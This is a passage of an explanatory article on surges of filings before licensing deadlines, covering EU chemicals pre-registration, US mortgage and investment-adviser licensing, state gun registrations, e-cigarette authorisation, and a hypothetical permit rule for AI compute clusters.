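# Registration rushes before licensing deadlines: causes, cases and design, including compute licensing

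## The dates and thresholds in a licensing rule

A registration rush is a surge of filings before a licensing deadline, beyond what the regulated activity would produce by itself. In 2008 the European Union expected about 200,000 advance filings under its new chemicals law (Chemistry World, *Flood of pre-registrations expected for 1 December deadline*). The European Chemicals Agency, which ran the scheme, received about 2.75 million (*List of Pre-Registered Substances Published*, 2008).

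A rush can arise from two ordinary features of a rule: a threshold, the size or quantity above which it applies, and a start date, the day it takes effect. People learn of both in advance, and in the meantime they can file papers, buy equipment, finish projects or shrink to stay below the threshold. Their choice depends largely on what the rule rewards. This now matters for artificial intelligence because several AI laws pair a threshold with a deadline, and some proposals would require permits for large-scale computing itself.

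### Registration, notification and licensing

Registering means putting oneself or a product on an official list and supplying the required information. The authority may check the entry, but it does not first decide whether the activity should go ahead. Registration can still require a lot of paperwork. Under the EU chemicals law, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year has to submit a technical dossier on its properties and safe handling (ECHA, 2008).

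Notification is usually lighter than licensing, because a firm tells the authority a fact and carries on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes how developers of general-purpose AI models have to notify the Commission when the computation behind a model passes a set threshold. Passing it also brings other duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, so even a simple notice can have costly consequences.

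The OECD defines licensing and permitting as formal approval before an activity begins, so applicants must wait for that approval. Inspection and enforcement typically come later.

The US SAFE Act of 2008 uses both registration and licensing for mortgage loan originators, the people who take a borrower's application and negotiate the terms for pay. Bank employees register in a national database, while most other originators also need a state licence, according to the *Secure and Fair Enforcement Mortgage Licensing Act FAQs* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. To get the licence, an applicant must take at least 20 hours of approved courses, pass a written test and undergo a background check with fingerprints, according to the housing department's *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (HUD, 2009). A felony conviction in the past seven years disqualifies the applicant.

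This difference affects what people rush to do. When filing takes little money or effort, people who are unsure whether they need to file will often do it anyway. When the authority can refuse an application or take months to decide, applicants have a reason to already be at work, with the right to continue, when the rule takes effect.

### Compute, FLOP and training runs

AI policy often sets the threshold in terms of compute, which means the processing used to train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which measures operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOPS does 10^15 operations a second, so in a day, which has 86,400 seconds, it does 86,400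 petaFLOP.

During a training run, a developer's chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Erben and colleagues discuss two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the speed each reaches in practice and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, but reach 40 per cent of that in practice, together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), that comes to roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of 10^26 FLOP would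 take these chips about 290 days.

An owner can avoid a threshold on the size of a cluster (a group of chips that work together) by training the same model on fewer chips for longer, for example half as many chips for twice as long. This does not avoid a threshold on total operations, which stay the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites proposals of both kinds, such as 10^20 FLOPS (operations per second) for a cluster or 10^25 FLOP (total operations) for a run.

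According to Erben and colleagues, one advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's compute before development starts, which gives an authority time to prepare before the model's release. A developer can also use that estimate to work out whether a rule will cover next year's run, which helps if it wants to act before the rule takes effect.

### The timeline of a rule

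Suppose a government requires a permit to run a cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips. Permit holders must carry out a safety test before each large training run. Because the power grid is short of capacity, the government also caps the total number of chips that permit holders may run at 200,000, and it will divide that total in proportion to how many chips each was running on a certain day. Rationing by licence is fairly common; the OECD mentions spectrum, water and land. The dates and figures here are invented.

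| Date | Term | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | Announcement date | Owners first learn that the rule is likely |
| 30 June 2030 | Cut-off date | Owners with a cluster running on this day, of any size, count as existing operators; their chips on this day set their share of the cap |
| 30 September 2030 | Filing deadline | Last day for existing operators to apply and gain the right to run above the threshold while the authority decides |
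| 1 January 2031 | Start date | Duties and penalties begin to bind |

The notice period is the year between the announcement and the start date. A filing deadline is a kind of cut-off date, by which an owner must submit a form rather than have a machine. Provisional permission is the right to continue while an application is pending.

Chips that an owner switches on by the end of June 2030 give it a larger claim on the capped total, but chips switched on later do not. From July to September, an existing operator can still benefit from applying for a permit. If the permit office takes eight months over each application, one that applies on 30 September hears back at the end of May and can stay above the threshold for the five months from 1 January. A newcomer that applies on the same day has to stay at 10,000 chips while it waits. From October to December, neither new chips nor new applications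 earn special treatment, but an owner can still train a model without the safety test. From 1 January 2031, an owner's treatment depends on how many chips it is running and whether it has permission.

A leaked draft or a minister's speech can set the announcement date before the rule is officially published, and an owner who hears early has longer to buy. The government could also choose a look-back date, which is a cut-off at or before the announcement. If it had counted only the chips running on 1 January 2030, buying more in the spring would not have increased an owner's share.

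### Extra time for people already at work

The SAFE Act shows how such dates move. HUD's 2009 proposal would have let states give unlicensed people until 31 July 2010 to obtain a licence, and those licensed under an older state system until 31 December 2010. HUD chose these dates because some two-year licences dated from as late as December 2008, and licences in the national registry expired every 31 December.

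HUD refused to allow grandfathering, by which it meant permanently waiving some requirements for experienced originators. The term is often used more broadly for any treatment that favors existing activities or past users over newcomers, and in that sense five extra months is a mild form of grandfathering.

Both dates passed before HUD finished the rule. The final version, HUD's *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (2011), replaced them with a single date, 29 August 2011, which removed the head start, though states could ask for later dates in cases of unusual hardship. The regulation now in force, in the CFPB's *Effective date of state requirements imposed on individuals*, still has a separate paragraph for people with earlier permission, but it gives the same date. That paragraph covers only people whose state had required a formal, revocable permission to do the work, so experience alone does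 not qualify. This condition is useful because an old licence is harder to invent than a claim of past activity.

The SAFE Act rule for bank employees took effect on 1 October 2010, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Final SAFE Act Rule* (2010), a note by the law firm Goodwin. But regulators did not expect the registry to accept applications before 28 January 2011, and employees then had 180 days to register. On that schedule, the registration deadline fell nearly ten months after the effective date. Anyone looking for a rush in the records would have to look before the registration deadline.

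### Four responses, and ordinary late filing

A rush in the strict sense adds filings that the activity would not have produced. Applicants can all file at the last minute without adding any. Suppose 40 owners run clusters above the threshold and plan to continue. If all 40 apply on the last two days of September, the permit office may be overwhelmed, but the total is still 40, and nobody has bought a chip or moved a project because of the rule. The wider set of responses also includes changes in the size or timing of the activity.

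Half of the 2008 chemicals filings arrived in the last three weeks, an ECHA spokesman said in Chemistry World's *The EU's massive Reach scheme for the registration, evaluation and authorisation*, which alone would not be unusual. But the total also exceeded the forecast, which he attributed mainly to several companies that had filed for existing substances wholesale. The forecast is an unreliable baseline, though. Chemistry World also reported that officials had underestimated the number of imported substances, so some of the excess must have been filings that firms would have needed to make anyway.

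Protective registration means filing in case a permit turns out to be needed. An owner with 9,000 chips and no firm plan to grow applies in September, because the form costs little and an application on file would let the owner pass 10,000 in the new year without waiting. An owner who cannot tell whether two linked sites count as one cluster might do the same. Unlike a late filer, who knows the rule applies and would have to file even if the deadline offered no advantage, a protective filer may never need the permit, and many such applications are never pursued. According to analytica-world's *ECHA publishes an updated list of pre-registered substances*, ECHA did not expect firms to go on to register all of the roughly 143,000 substances on its list.

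Expanding an activity to earn a larger share costs more, because the owner has to buy machines. Suppose the owners who will need permits have 200,000 chips between them at the announcement, exactly the cap, and one of them has 20,000, a tenth. It doubles to 40,000 by the end of June while the others add none. It now has 18 per cent of the 220,000 chips, so its permit covers about 36,400. It has gained about 16,400 permitted chips, and the other owners together have lost as many. If every owner doubles, their shares stay the same and half of the country's 400,000 chips have to stand idle. The expansion may not show in the number or timing of forms, because each owner still files one. But the rule made the extra chips worth buying, whereas a late filer registers a cluster that would have existed anyway.

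A developer can also finish an activity before the new rules start. If it plans a 90-day training run for spring 2031, it can instead start by 3 October 2030, finish by 31 December and skip the safety test. Total training over the two years may stay the same, with more of it before the start date and less after. This developer avoids the new conditions for that run, while a late filer accepts them and only delays the paperwork.

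Much then depends on when a run counts as finished. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what AI developers publish about training, recommends disclosing the total compute used across all stages of training the final model. For development time, its guidance mentions both training alone and training followed by evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If a permit rule used the longer definition, the developer would have to start well before October.

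Finally, an owner can stay below the threshold. With 11,000 chips, it can sell 1,000, or split the cluster between two sites if the rule counts each site separately. Selling chips may slow training only slightly, since a run that takes 82 days on 11,000 chips takes 90 on 10,000. When many owners stay below the threshold, cluster sizes show bunching, with unusually many just under it. This reduces the number of filings and is lawful if the owner really is below the threshold. But the authority receives no form in this case, just as when an owner files late or evades the rule, so it has to know how many chips the owner is running to tell these cases apart.

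## Why some firms file early and others never file

A firm that is unsure whether it needs a registration can weigh the cost of filing against the cost of going without. It should file when

c < pL + v

Here c is the cost of filing, including whatever the firm gives away by disclosing its activity, and p is the chance that the firm will need the registration. L is the loss if it needs the registration and doesn't have it. The last term, v, is the value of keeping an option open, such as returning to a product the firm has dropped.

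### A cheap form and 1,000 products

In an invented example, the form takes a clerk half an hour, so c is €20. A firm that turns out to need a registration it lacks loses €50,000 because it has to take the product off the market for some months. Leaving v aside, the firm should file whenever p is above 20/50,000, or one chance in 2,500. Few firms can be that certain a rule does not cover them.

A firm with 1,000 products that might need registration would pay €20,000 to file for all of them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of needing it, filing saves the firm an expected €500,000, although the firm will never use about 990 of the filings. It could ask a lawyer to check each product first, but an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than a filing. Decisions like this help explain why the EU received many more chemicals filings than it expected.

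The option value can justify a filing even when p is zero. Suppose the firm has stopped making a product but sees a 1 per cent chance of starting again, in which case an existing registration would save it €3,000 in delays. Then v is €30, which is more than the €20 cost of filing the form.

A higher filing cost would lead the firm to file for fewer products. If the form required €2,000 of test data for each product, the firm would file only for products with p above 4 per cent. It would file for none if p were 1 per cent for all 1,000 products.

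Whether a firm files also depends on when it has to pay. *The Price of Submission* (2026), a paper on charging authors who submit their work for review, derives a similar cut-off. If the fee is upfront and non-refundable, authors submit when the attempt is worth at least the fee. A fee due later, whatever the outcome, has the same effect if its present value is the same and someone can enforce payment. A fee due only on acceptance sets no such minimum. In the example above, a €10,000 charge payable with the form would raise the minimum p to about 20 per cent. If the firm owed the €10,000 only on using the registration, the charge would reduce L to €40,000, and the firm would still file whenever p is above 0.05 per cent.

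### Why filings arrive late

A firm that thinks filing is probably worthwhile still has to decide when to file. If it waits, the authority may publish guidance that shows the firm is exempt, or at least explains how to fill in the form. But the portal may fail on the last day, or someone may forget the deadline.

Suppose filing costs a firm €2,000, and guidance due just before the deadline has a 40 per cent chance of showing that the firm is exempt. Waiting saves an expected €800. There is a 60 per cent chance that the firm will still have to file, and if the portal then has a 1 per cent chance of failing, with a loss of €50,000, the expected loss is €300 (0.6 × 0.01 × €50,000). The expected saving is larger, so the firm does better to wait. But if other firms make the same calculation and all wait, and the last-day traffic raises the chance of failure to 5 per cent, the expected loss becomes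 €1,500, and each firm would have done better to file early.

Half of the EU chemicals filings came in the last three weeks, although by this reasoning firms should file a €20 form at once, because waiting saves only €8. Part of the reason is probably that people leave paperwork until it is due. *How to organize an online conference* (2021), based on an astronomy meeting, reports that at most half of the abstracts arrive more than a week before the deadline, and warns that early numbers are a poor guide to the final total. A regulator that uses early filings to decide how many staff it needs could misjudge the total in the same way.

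Posting a form just before the deadline can be risky too. Connecticut required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines to file by the end of 2013, and some complained to Connecticut Public (2014) that they had missed the deadline despite posting their forms on 31 December. Six weeks later the state agreed to accept forms signed and notarised by 1 January and postmarked by 4 January. It expected to accept 160 more weapon applications and 398 more magazine declarations as a result. Many late posters therefore lost nothing, but they could not have known that in December.

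### Investment advisers who were told to wait

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, raised the threshold for federal regulation of registered investment advisers (RIAs) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from $25 million to $100 million of client assets. Firms below the new threshold had to move to state registration, originally by 21 July 2011, but could choose when to file before the deadline. InvestmentNews' *Why registering with states early may be a mistake for RIAs* (November 2010) put the number of these firms at about 4,200. Some were already filing because they feared a backlog at the state offices.

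The article advised against filing early because regulators had not yet settled how the transition would work, so early filers would probably have to amend their forms. One consultant compared filing then to "picking your cards before you even know what the game is". States also charged for the whole calendar year, commonly $200 for a firm and $100 for each adviser. At those rates, a firm with three advisers that registered in two states would pay $1,000 for the last weeks of 2010 and another $1,000 for 2011. A firm that merged with another might also pass the $100 million threshold and not need state registration. Wisconsin's regulator told InvestmentNews that she had asked advisers not to file until the new year.

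L was small for these firms because they were usually advised to keep their SEC registration until the state confirmed the new one. Most of them waited. The trade magazine Financial Advisor warned of a bottleneck but also reported that few firms had moved, although they had been free to do so since the law passed.

Waiting turned out well because the deadline moved and fewer firms had to switch than predicted. In April 2011 an SEC official wrote that reprogramming the filing system would take until the end of the year, and that he expected the commission to consider moving the deadline into 2012 (SEC, 2011). In the final timetable, the SEC kept existing registrants registered until 1 January 2012 and gave the smaller firms until 28 June to register with their states. In 2009 the state regulators' association, NASAA, had predicted that about 4,000 firms would move, according to InvestmentNews'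 *Fewer advisers than expected switch to state oversight* (2013), but its final report, *The IA Switch*, counted just over 2,100. Firms can grow, merge or close in three years, so the forecast may have been right when NASAA made it. But any firm that filed in 2010 and then outgrew the threshold had paid for a filing it didn't need.

Many firms then waited until very late. *Tardy RIA state filers subject to 'deregistration' by SEC* (Jamieson, 2012), published on the day of the deadline, reported that the SEC expected 2,400 firms to switch and had sent alerts during the last two months to about 1,500 that had not filed in their home states. Some states had fallen behind with their reviews. The state regulators' association, NASAA (2012), said the same day that the vast majority of firms had switched or were doing so, and urged the "stragglers" to start. A firm that missed the deadline risked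 losing its federal registration, although one consultant expected some leniency for those that had at least applied.

### How customers and competitors spread a rush

Customers, as well as the regulator, can raise the loss L. Suppose a manufacturer decides to buy only from suppliers with a registration number, because a supplier's lapse could stop its production line. A supplier that is almost certainly exempt now sees a 5 per cent chance of losing a €40,000 contract if it doesn't file. Its expected loss is €2,000 and the form costs €20, so it files. If suppliers then ask the same of the firms they buy from, one manufacturer's policy can lead to filings several steps up the supply chain, from firms that the law may not cover.

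A firm's decision also depends on whether its competitors have registered. If none of the firms selling a product has registered, customers have no registered seller to switch to, and the authority will probably face pressure to allow more time. Once one seller registers, customers can switch to it, and the others may never win them back. A rival's filing can also suggest to other firms that its lawyers may have concluded that the rule applies, which raises those firms' estimates of p even if the rival was only being careful.

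When an office reviews each application, every new one lengthens the wait for those filed after it, so a firm that expects others to file early has a reason to file even earlier. Of these effects, only this one appears in the adviser case, where the early filers spoke of a logjam. It was fairly weak there, probably because advisers could keep working under their old registration while they waited.

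### What firms do before a rule is final

The advisers knew that the law had passed. Firms also have to decide what to do about proposals that may never take effect, and p then has to include the chance that they do.

*Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) tracked 42,934 US federal rule proposals from 1995 to 2023. Of those that agencies had resolved, 67 per cent became final rules, 30 per cent were dropped and the rest had mixed outcomes. The proposals that became final rules took an average of 640 days from first announcement. The median was 363 days, so a minority of very slow rules pulls up the average.

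To measure how firms reacted, the study first had to identify which proposals mattered to which firm. It took descriptions of proposals from the Unified Agenda, an official list of rules in preparation that appears twice a year, and sorted the text into 100 topics using a topic model, software that groups words which tend to occur together. It then applied the same model to transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investors. A firm's exposure is the share of its call on each topic multiplied by the volume of pending proposals on that topic, added up over all 100. For example, if agencies are working on the equivalent of 40 proposals about lending and 10 about hospitals, a firm that spends 30 per cent of its call on lending and 5 per cent on hospitals gets 12 from the first topic and 0.5 from the second. One advantage of this measure is that it can pick up a firm's exposure even if the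 firm doesn't mention regulation.

The study compared each firm with itself over time, from 2008 to 2021, while allowing for trends in its industry and the rules already in force. When exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), the cost of goods sold rose by 0.31 per cent of the firm's assets and overheads by 0.10 per cent, while net income fell by 0.1 per cent of assets. The effects on costs and income were more than twice as large for proposals that were more likely to become final. Capital investment also fell, almost entirely in response to proposals unlike the agency's usual work. Costs rose more for small firms than for big ones.

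Chang and colleagues considered whether firms would increase production before rules became final, which could have raised profits for a while. On average, they found the reverse. This fits the filing inequality reasonably well. A one-in-three chance that the rule never arrives raises the minimum p for a €20 form only from 0.04 to 0.06 per cent, so a firm can still file for almost everything, but the same uncertainty is a good reason to delay a factory that costs millions.

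The study is weaker evidence on rushes. It covers costs and investment, not filings, and an average over thousands of proposals could hide a rush before a few of them. Agencies also don't choose at random which firms to regulate. A struggling firm may have rising costs and attract regulators' attention for the same reason, and the study acknowledges that its controls cannot fully settle which causes which. One result also changed sign between versions. The abstract of the 2023 *Follow the Pipeline* reported that exposed firms spent more on lobbying, but the 2024 text found that, among firms that lobbied at all, greater exposure was associated with spending about $100,000 less on it a year.

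Studies of single rules also differ on whether people act before a rule binds. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, found that banks changed their business models to reduce their exposure to Basel III, an international set of bank rules, before its adoption. But *Anticipatory Effects of Regulation in Open Access* found no such response to groundwater limits in California that do not yet bind. It compared neighbouring agencies that face different restrictions and found no difference in pumping or in water-intensive investment. The study's explanation is that landowners discount the future heavily. At 15 per cent a year, a loss of €50,000 in 20 years is equivalent to a loss of about €3,000 today, so even a certain loss may not justify much effort now.

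### When the declaration itself is the risk

So far c has been mostly time and money, but it can be much higher when filing gives the authority a list of people or property that it might later restrict or seize. Suppose a collector owns a $2,000 rifle and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the state will one day confiscate registered rifles. Registering the rifle has an expected cost of $200, before any fee. For this owner, p is the chance of being caught without the registration. If p is 1 per cent and being caught would cost $5,000, not registering has an expected cost of only $50, so the collector does not file, even though the law clearly covers the rifle.

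Illinois banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and some other weapons in January 2023. Existing owners could keep theirs if they registered them before 1 January 2024. By then 29,357 people had declared 68,992 firearms, according to *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline* (Bishop, 2024). The number of people registered had nearly doubled in the final week, but it was still only 1.2 per cent of the state's 2.4 million firearm licence holders.

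After the school shooting at Sandy Hook, Connecticut passed a law in April 2013 that let owners keep newly banned rifles if they registered them by 31 December. The state police had received 47,916 applications by then, plus another 2,100 that were incomplete, according to Haar (2014), *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, a column for the Hartford Courant.

Neither Illinois nor Connecticut knew how many weapons or owners its law covered. The Illinois State Police declined to give a projection, according to WTTW's *Gun Owners in Illinois Are Now Required to Register Assault Weapons* (2023). A Connecticut official told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state knew no more about this than about how many residents possessed illegal drugs. The calculated share of weapons that owners declared therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of the total one uses.

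| State | Declared | Possible total | Where the total comes from | Share declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 29,357 people | About 79,000 people | Assumes 50,000 silent owners, in line with sellers' "tens of thousands" | 37% |
| Illinois | 29,357 people | 480,000 people | National poll figure applied to all licence holders | 6% |
| Illinois | 68,992 firearms | 10 million firearms | One retailer's guess | 0.7% |
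| Connecticut | About 50,000 firearms | 115,000 firearms | Background checks on rifle buyers | 43% |
| Connecticut | About 50,000 firearms | 350,000 firearms | Industry estimate from sales and manufacturing | 14% |

The retailer's guess, reported by WBEZ (2024), a Chicago public radio station, is hard to believe because it implies more than four banned weapons for every licence holder in Illinois. The poll figure comes from a later WBEZ (2024) analysis, which cited a 2022 survey where 20 per cent of US gun owners said they had an AR-15, the best-known rifle of this type. The poll could give too high a total, because a licence holder may not own a gun and Illinois may differ from the country as a whole. About 30 per cent of its licence holders live in Cook County, which had banned many of these weapons in 2013. The total could also be too low, because the state law covers much more than the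 AR-15.

Connecticut's two estimates both come from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association. The higher one is based on national sales and manufacturing figures, which in 2011 suggested 1.2 million rifles in the state, 372,000 of them with large magazines. For the lower one, the association assumed that a quarter of the 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998 were for AR-15s, matching their share of rifle sales over the period. Haar notes that this probably undercounts, since checks rose sharply in the years when the AR-15 was most popular, and private sales did not require one until April 2014. But some owners had sold their rifles or moved them out of state by the deadline, so those rifles no longer needed registering. The unit is also uncertain, since NRA-ILA (2014), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, gives 350,000 as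 the number of owners rather than rifles. If owners had three or four rifles each, as Haar supposes, there would be more than a million rifles.

On any of these estimates, many owners did not register, though fear of later confiscation is only one possible reason. Some Illinois owners thought the law unconstitutional and refused on principle. Others saw little chance of being caught, since more than 80 county sheriffs had said their officers would not enforce the law or comply with it, according to WBEZ. And some did not know whether the law covered their guns. The state police filed an emergency rule in September and opened the portal in October, but formally adopted the final rules only in mid-January, so owners who waited for the final rules missed the deadline.

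The penalties may also have mattered. Keeping an unregistered rifle was a felony in Connecticut, but a first offence was a misdemeanour in Illinois. Illinois has more than three times Connecticut's population, yet its owners declared only about 40 per cent more firearms. This is consistent with a larger L producing more filings, but the two states differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

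In Illinois, the risk of filing rose again after the deadline. The state police kept the portal open and pointed out that the law set no penalty for late forms, but a gun dealer told WBEZ that anyone who filed late would be admitting to having an illegal weapon. Still, more than 6,000 people registered another 11,802 firearms in January. For them at least, fear of being on a list was probably not the main obstacle, since they registered when doing so had become riskier.

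## Filings that buy time: chemicals in the EU and e-cigarettes in the US

A firm that already sells a product can sometimes keep selling it just by filing a form on time. Under the EU chemicals law in 2008, filing the form gave firms a later deadline for the full application. In 2020, a US court provisionally allowed e-cigarette makers that filed on time to keep selling. A poor filing can gain a firm as much time as a good one.

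Suppose a product earns €10,000 a month and the authority takes 18 months to decide an application. Even an application certain to fail is worth €180,000, because the firm can keep selling the product until the refusal. A better application is worth more only because sales might continue after the decision. In the filing inequality, p is close to 1 for a product already on the market, and L includes all the sales the firm would lose by stopping at once, so even an expensive application can be worth filing.

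A long queue makes such a filing more valuable. If other firms' applications delay a decision to three years, the hopeless application is worth €360,000. Long queues usually deter people from joining, but this applicant benefits from the wait. A newcomer that cannot sell its product until the authority approves it wants a short queue.

### What a pre-registration secured

The EU law REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) made companies responsible for testing the substances they make or import (Stefanini 2008, *As REACH Preregistration Ends, Questions Remain*). Officials expected it to cover about 30,000 substances already in use. To spread the work, the law set later deadlines for registering these substances, but only for firms that pre-registered them between 1 June and 1 December 2008. Pre-registration was free and required no test data, and little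 more than the name of the substance and the details of the manufacturer or importer.

The later deadline depended mainly on how much of the substance the firm made or imported.

| Quantity per firm per year | Deadline for full registration | Time after pre-registration closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 30 November 2010 | 2 years |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2013 | 4½ years |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2018 | 9½ years |

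Some hazardous substances, including known carcinogens, had the 2010 deadline even in smaller quantities.

A firm that missed the December deadline had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier and paid the registration fee, according to ECHA's *Companies Submitted Over 2 Million Pre-registrations by the Deadline* (2008). For a firm making or importing five tonnes a year of a fairly harmless substance, filing the short form postponed the dossier by nine and a half years.

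The law allowed a firm that first reached one tonne a year after 1 December 2008 to pre-register late and still get the same deadlines, so firms should not have needed to pre-register substances they did not yet sell. Some companies did so anyway, in case they decided to sell them later, according to Chemistry World. They may not have known about the exception, or pre-registering may have taken so little effort that they did not check.

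### From 200,000 filings to 2.75 million

ECHA took on 200 staff to handle the 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations the European Commission expected in June 2008. By the summer, people in the industry thought the forecast was too low. Jo Lloyd of REACHReady, an advice service set up by the UK's chemical trade association, told Chemistry World to expect between 500,000 and 1 million. The counts ECHA released over the following months exceeded her figures too.

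| Date in 2008 | Pre-registrations | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 32,191 | 4,627 |
| 15 September | 352,641 | 9,062 |
| 25 November | 1.8 million | |
| 1 December (deadline) | 2.2 million | 65,655 |
| 9 December | 2.6 million | |
| Late December | 2.75 million | About 65,000 |

The total kept rising after the deadline because ECHA still had large files waiting in its system. The final count was about 150,000 substances, according to *REACH*, the agency's announcement of the list. That is roughly 42 filings per company.

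Stefanini reports that the last days brought more than 109,000 filings on 27 November, almost 97,000 on the 28th and more than 80,000 on the 30th. Chemistry World's figure of about 200,000 a day is hard to reconcile with these counts and was probably a weekly average. Three weeks at that daily rate would have produced over 4 million filings, and the magazine's report before the deadline compared the same number with weekly rates.

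A few companies account for much of the early growth. *REACH concern amid 350,000 pre-registrations* (Process Engineering, 2008) reports that by mid-September ECHA had found two companies that had pre-registered the whole EC inventory, the official list of some 100,000 substances. If each filed for every entry, those two made more than half of the 352,641 filings at that date. The figures by country fit this explanation, since the UK and Germany had about 140,000 filings each and no other country had as many as 18,000.

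ECHA objected that filing for everything defeated the purpose of the list, and limited bulk files to 10,000 substances unless its helpdesk approved more. By then, every substance in the inventory was already on the list. The distributor Azelis eventually pre-registered more than 100,000 chemicals so that nobody could ban any of its mixtures, according to Chemistry World. BASF, the world's largest chemicals company, submitted about 40,000 filings for some 8,000 products. It made many of these products in Europe and also reimported similar ones from outside the EU.

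Besides the whole-inventory filings, ECHA blamed precautionary duplicates, where several companies in the same supply chain each filed for the same substance. A buyer might file so it could import the substance itself if its supplier's paperwork was faulty.

Uncertainty about the rules increased the number of filings and delayed many of them. During pre-registration, the Commission decided that carbon and graphite would not be exempt after all. Cefic, the European industry association, advised companies to file first for the substances they were sure about and decide on doubtful ones later. This moved many filings into the weeks when ECHA's system was most strained.

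When the last deadline passed in May 2018, ECHA counted about 88,000 full registrations for roughly 21,500 substances. That is one registration for every 31 pre-registrations, and about one substance for every seven on the 2008 list. The comparison is rough because the 2018 figures include some substances that were new to the market, and because a firm that gave up a product in 2015 may have fully intended to register it in 2008. Still, the officials' estimate of 30,000 substances was fairly close. They badly underestimated how many pre-registrations firms would file for each substance, and how many they would file for substances nobody planned to register.

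Some firms that needed to file probably didn't. ECHA told Chemistry World that it was extremely difficult to know whether all companies had met their obligations. About 60 per cent of filings came from Germany, the UK and France, and a third of the companies that filed were British, although the UK produced only 12 per cent of the region's chemicals. This led to speculation that many firms elsewhere had missed the deadline. The head of a British distributors' association said he would not be surprised if some companies kept selling without having filed, and expected some national authorities to "turn a blind eye".

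### A slow website and crowded groups

The rush strained ECHA's computer systems at both the start and the end of the six months. Companies with many products needed a tool for submitting files of up to 500 substances at a time. ECHA promised it for mid-June, but it did not work until 22 July. Until October, fewer than 2,000 people used the system at once during peak hours. By late November more than 4,000 did, and ECHA had to add capacity several times. On the last day it opened a simple web form as a backup.

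ECHA could not extend the deadline itself. The date was written into the law, so changing it would have needed approval from both the member states' governments and the European Parliament. In the end the system kept working, and lawyers quoted by Stefanini praised the agency for this. Its helpdesk also handled about 2,500 questions on pre-registration in the final two weeks.

The more lasting damage was to data sharing, which was the reason for having a pre-registration stage. ECHA used the filings to group companies with the same substance into a substance information exchange forum (SIEF). Members could then submit one joint dossier and pool their test results, so that firms did not repeat the same animal experiments. The list therefore needed to show which companies really intended to register each substance.

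With 2.75 million filings for 150,000 substances, the average group had about 18 members, but Chemistry World reported that some were thought to have more than 2,000. In a group of 2,000, 40 companies that planned to register would have to find each other among 1,960 others that might not answer, and then agree on who would pay for the tests. The law had no rules on voting or on how to organise a group. Many firms formed smaller private consortia instead. A company that had filed for the whole inventory belonged to some 100,000 groups, and ECHA warned that taking part in them would be unmanageable.

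Customers were also supposed to be able to check the list for substances they used and alert ECHA if one was missing, since that could mean nobody planned to keep supplying it. Once the list contained everything, they could no longer use it to tell which supplies might end.

ECHA then had to clean up the entries. It removed filings for things that were not substances, such as "shoes", merged different names for the same chemical and deleted filings from companies outside the region. ECHA's *List of Pre-registered Substances to Be Published by 1 January* (2008) warned that many entries had no identification number and that the first list would be preliminary. The groups were closed during the cleanup, and from 5 January they reopened only for companies and filings that had passed a first check. ECHA also reminded companies that they could not lawfully sell a pre-registration, so a firm could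 not legally profit by filing for substances and selling the places to latecomers.

Unnecessary filings made more work for others than for the firms that submitted them. A firm spent a few minutes on its filing, but ECHA had to check it and the serious registrants had to write to the firm.

### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

The US e-cigarette form was much harder to complete properly, but firms still filed for millions of products. Under a 2009 law, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell any new tobacco product, meaning one that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The law at first covered cigarettes and a few similar products. The FDA's Deeming Rule, issued in May 2016, extended it to e-cigarettes from 8 August 2016.

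Almost every e-cigarette was new in this sense, so strict enforcement would have taken them off the market that August. The FDA therefore said it would hold off enforcing the authorisation requirement for products that were on the market on 8 August 2016. Products launched later did not qualify. Firms had known of the final rule for about 90 days before this cut-off date.

The length of time these older products could stay on the market changed twice more. Two lawsuits from opposite sides give the same main dates: Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by health groups, and Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), whose lead plaintiffs are two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria.

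| Source of the deadline | Last day to apply | Time on the market while the application was pending |
|---|---|---|
| Deeming Rule, 2016 | August 2018, later November 2018 | 12 months |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | August 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Federal court, 2019–20 | 9 September 2020 | Up to one year |

Health groups had challenged the 2017 guidance because it let unreviewed products stay on sale with no end date. In May 2019 a federal judge agreed that the FDA had exceeded its powers. He gave manufacturers ten months to apply, and later extended the deadline to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic. Many companies had been planning to apply in 2021 or 2022, so they suddenly had much less time.

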